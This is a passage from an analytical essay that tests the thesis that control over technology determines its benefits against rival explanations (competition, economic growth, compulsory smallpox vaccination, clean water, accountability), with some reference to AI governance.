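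The remedy assumes that people can tell where a line of invention will lead. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote *The Machinery of Power* and works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, discusses this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, though not in reference to the book. To steer technology, someone has to find two workable paths at a point where a little extra effort would determine which one gets developed, and then foresee the consequences of each. If people could reliably spot the next workable invention, investors would already be funding it. Dafoe still thinks steering is worth attempting in some cases. He gives the example of seat belts, which people could have developed before fast cars instead of decades after them.

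*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, puts more weight on what happens after the invention. A later guide to the essay argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. If so, hospitals, employers and regulators would have many chances to shape the effects, even if nobody had chosen the right direction at the start. Radio supports this view, since its effect on German voters reversed without the transmitters having to change.

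### Competition

Dafoe argues that competition drives people to take up technologies that make them worse off. Critics of the idea that technology drives history often say that it merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose their land, trade or independence.

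Suppose a valley can feed 100 healthy foragers or 1,000 shorter, sicker farmers. Any forager might prefer to keep foraging, but if the two groups fight over the valley, the farmers will probably win. Farming then spreads even though it makes the typical person less healthy. Dafoe thinks something like this may have happened, and that the median person's welfare probably fell between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

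His main historical example is Japan, which was able to refuse a technology only until someone who had adopted it arrived. On his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop making guns, and for about two centuries the sea protected Japan from the consequences. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and said he would return the next year with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

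Dafoe chose Japan because the pressure was visible there, and he admits that most cases are less clear. His interviewer objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and doesn't plan its housing around fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has weakened, though he thinks fear of falling behind a rival still drives much policy.

Economic competition can also use up a technology's benefits. The guide to *AI as Normal Technology* cites legal services and scientific research as fields where higher productivity can simply intensify an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, neither is more likely to win, and the judge has twice as much to read.

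Competition explains farming and factory discipline better than it explains the pill, which women took up because it suited them. Competition can also make rulers treat people well. European governments that needed healthy workers and soldiers had a reason to look after them, and in the early nineteenth century Prussia required its soldiers to be vaccinated against smallpox but let civilians choose. A state under this kind of pressure protects the people who help it win, so it would have little reason to protect anyone whose work and military service AI had made unnecessary.

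### Growth

Many economists and investors think that who controls a technology matters much less than whether it makes people richer. Marc Andreessen argues this in an essay for his venture capital firm, a16z. When a technology raises productivity, he says, prices fall and people have money left over to spend on other things, which creates new industries and jobs. Wages rise too, because employers compete for workers who have become more productive. The owners can't keep the gains to themselves, because they make the most money by selling to as many people as possible. Cars, electricity and mobile phones all started as luxuries and ended up almost everywhere.

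This explanation is a serious alternative to the control thesis because it accounts for the largest improvement in living standards on record. British workers lived far better in 1900 than in 1800, although mills still locked out workers who arrived late. It also explains why people with no say over factories gained from cheap cloth.

The argument is weaker on who bears the losses. Suppose a town has 100 households with equal incomes, and each spends a tenth of its income on cloth. Machines halve the price of cloth and also halve the incomes of the five households that weave it. The other 95 households each gain 5%, or 4.75 household incomes in total, while the weavers lose about 2.5, so the town is richer overall but the weavers are ruined. Andreessen would expect them or their children to find better work eventually, as many did, but a weaver of forty could die before that happened.

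Ricardo's point that machines can make an extra worker less valuable also counts against Andreessen's argument about wages. Selling a technology to everyone protects people only when they are the customers. A company that makes monitoring software does best by selling it to every employer, which doesn't help the workers being monitored. Enslaved people had no wages, so they couldn't benefit from the cotton boom as customers.

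Even Andreessen's case depends on more than growth. He says the greatest risk of AI is that China might dominate the technology, because he believes its government sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control". If cheaper goods eventually made up for everything else, it would matter much less which government led in AI.

### Compulsory vaccination

Public health is the hardest case for the control thesis, because governments often saved lives by overruling people. Smallpox spreads easily, so each vaccinated child also protects others. If a case would infect R people in a place where nobody is immune, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population is above

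1 − 1 ÷ R.

If each case infects five others on average when nobody is immune (R = 5), the threshold for herd immunity is 80%, because at that level each case infects only one other person on average. A parent whose neighbours are nearly all immune can refuse the vaccine at little risk to her child. If many parents do the same, immunity falls below the threshold and the disease comes back.

Finland and England both tried to persuade people to be vaccinated against smallpox before making it compulsory. Finland began vaccinating in 1802, but coverage did not reliably exceed the 80% needed, according to Medical Xpress (2022). In 1883 it made vaccination compulsory for children over two and fined parents who refused. Its last smallpox case was in 1941. England offered free vaccination in 1840, made it compulsory for infants in 1853 and added penalties in 1867, according to *Patterns of smallpox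 mortality in London, England, over three centuries*.

In Glasgow, which has unusually good records, smallpox killed about 220 people a year in the decade to 1864, around the time Scotland made infant vaccination compulsory. It killed about 97 a year over the next decade and about five a year between 1875 and 1899. *Local infectious disease experience influences vaccine refusal rates* (Angelopoulos, Stewart and Mancy, 2023) gives these figures but doesn't attribute the whole fall to compulsion, since voluntary vaccination and the isolation of patients had already reduced deaths.

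After parents regained the right to refuse in 1907, refusal was more common in the parts of Glasgow that had suffered less in the epidemics of 1900–04. Parents seem to have judged the danger by what had happened nearby, which was a poor guide to the next epidemic.

Compulsion also had benefits in the United States. *The Economic and Health Effects* (Holtkamp, 2021) compared states that introduced vaccination requirements for schoolchildren at different times. The laws reduced smallpox, and people who grew up under them earned about 3% more as adults.

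The German evidence is less favourable to compulsion. In the kingdom of Württemberg, smallpox deaths fell from 2,000–3,000 a year before 1810 to roughly 180 a year over the following decade, though vaccination became compulsory only in 1818. In the 1840s, about 65% of children born in Stuttgart, Württemberg's capital, were vaccinated, compared with 66% in Berlin, where parents could choose. Muehlhoff (2025), in *When Diseases Return from the Epidemiological Honeymoon*, concludes that a law alone was not enough.

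Baden did much better, keeping coverage near or above the threshold in most years. It held vaccination days in every village twice a year, avoided the planting and harvest seasons, and got midwives, clergymen and rabbis to recommend the vaccine. One farmer said he had refused earlier because he couldn't have his children ill when the fields needed "all hands".

Even so, smallpox returned to all the German states in 1870–72 and killed more than 100,000 people. Protection from a childhood vaccination wears off, and few states had required a second dose. Infected adults could carry the disease much further than small children had, on a railway network that had roughly quadrupled in twenty years.

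Supporters of the control thesis can reply that a baby can't accept or refuse a vaccine, so someone else always decides. Compulsory infant vaccination moved that decision from parents to the state and left the child with no less control than before. This is a better reply than arguing that vaccination protects people's ability to live freely, but it doesn't work for adults, or for taxes and fines. It also implies that the state sometimes makes better use of power over a child than the parents do, which a thesis about who has control can't explain.

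### Clean water

Cities used milder compulsion to provide clean water, mainly by taxing people and giving everyone the same supply. It is hard to say how many lives this saved because the best-known estimate contained mistakes.

David Cutler and Grant Miller studied mortality in 13 large American cities from 1900 to 1936 and originally attributed 43% of the fall in total mortality to clean water. Anderson, Charles and Rees rechecked the data and found that 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths were wrong. Correcting them cut the estimated effect of clean water on infant mortality by two-thirds. According to NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, using census population figures throughout also halved the estimated effect on total mortality.

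In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (2022), Cutler and Miller accepted that there were clear mistakes and that the effects on infants were smaller, but still attributed 38% of the fall in total mortality to filtration. They thought much of the remaining disagreement came from population figures and from how each team treated years when a filter ran for only some months. Nobody has ideal population data for these cities, so the dispute may never be resolved.

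In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. Water filtration was associated with an 11% to 12% fall in infant mortality. They found no sign that chlorination, sewage treatment or rules on clean milk had contributed to the overall decline. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that none of the measures, including filtration, contributed substantially to it.

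Sewers may have done more in an earlier period. Alsan and Goldin (2019), in *Watersheds in Child Mortality*, studied Massachusetts between 1880 and 1920 and found that clean water and sewers worked best together. The two explain about a third of the fall in the logarithm of child mortality. To see what that means, suppose deaths halved from 200 to 100 per thousand children. A third of the logarithmic fall would take the rate from 200 to

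200 ÷ 2^(1/3) ≈ 159,

and other causes would account for the rest.

These estimates differ on how much of the decline clean water explains, but in all of them filtration or sewers saved many children. The families of those children usually had little say in these decisions. In a separate study that NBER describes, chlorination cut Black infant mortality by 9% and had no visible effect on White infant mortality. The historian Werner Troesken argued that cities gave Black residents fairly equal water and sewers partly because Black and White families lived almost side by side. Leaving some houses out would have been expensive, and White residents feared disease would spread to them. Black families therefore gained even where they had almost no political power, because the cities couldn't easily exclude them.

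### Does accountability explain more?

Perhaps power over others does harm mainly when the people who hold it don't have to answer to those they use it on. This would explain why most people accept health inspectors but fear secret police. Baden had one of the strictest vaccination laws in Germany, but it was also one of the least autocratic German states, and its constitution had guaranteed civil rights since 1818. India's sterilisation campaign took place while the government had suspended elections, and it ended after voters removed that government. By the summer of 1933, Germans could no longer vote out the people who ran the radio, as they could in 1930.

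Accountability explains these cases better than who controlled whom, but it has exceptions. In the 1840s, German governments became less willing to enforce vaccination because educated, politically organised citizens had turned against it. Listening to those citizens probably led to more deaths. Southern legislatures answered to White voters, but this did not help the people those voters owned. Parliament protected factory children decades before most working men could vote, and American cities piped clean water to people they could otherwise ignore without political risk.

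A vaccine has the same effect on the body whoever orders it, even in a dictatorship, as the argument from direct usefulness predicts. Accountability affects whether the doctor uses a clean needle, whether people trust him enough to turn up, and whether anyone can stop a campaign that goes wrong. Accountability is therefore a better guide than control to which kinds of compulsion are dangerous, but it doesn't explain why some compulsion does so much good.

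If accountability means answering to the people affected, it also overlaps with the control thesis, because voters who can dismiss a government share some control over it, even though none of them can refuse its orders alone. The thesis would be stronger if it counted this shared control as well as each person's ability to refuse. Vaccination in Baden would then be a weaker counterexample, but the clean water that reached Black families who had no vote would be just as strong a one.

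### Which explanations are real rivals

Cost largely determines who can own a technology, and competition helps explain why people adopt it even when they would rather not. The institutions described in *Power and Progress* determine who can give orders and who can bargain. These explanations are compatible with the control thesis because they show how some people came to have power over others. Competition is a rival explanation only where it harms people without putting anyone in charge, as it may have done to the first farmers.

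Economic growth and direct usefulness are rival explanations to the thesis. If growth matters most, people in places with similar incomes should fare about equally well, whoever is in control. If direct usefulness matters most, the same invention should do about as much good in any country that uses it. Clean water and vaccines come close to fitting this second prediction, but the good done by radio has varied greatly between countries.

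Oman and Equatorial Guinea offer a rough test of the first, because they had similar resource incomes but child mortality ended up far higher in Equatorial Guinea. Omanis' greater ability to threaten their ruler might explain the gap. But Oman's child mortality was already much lower in 1971, and two countries can differ in many ways unrelated to power.
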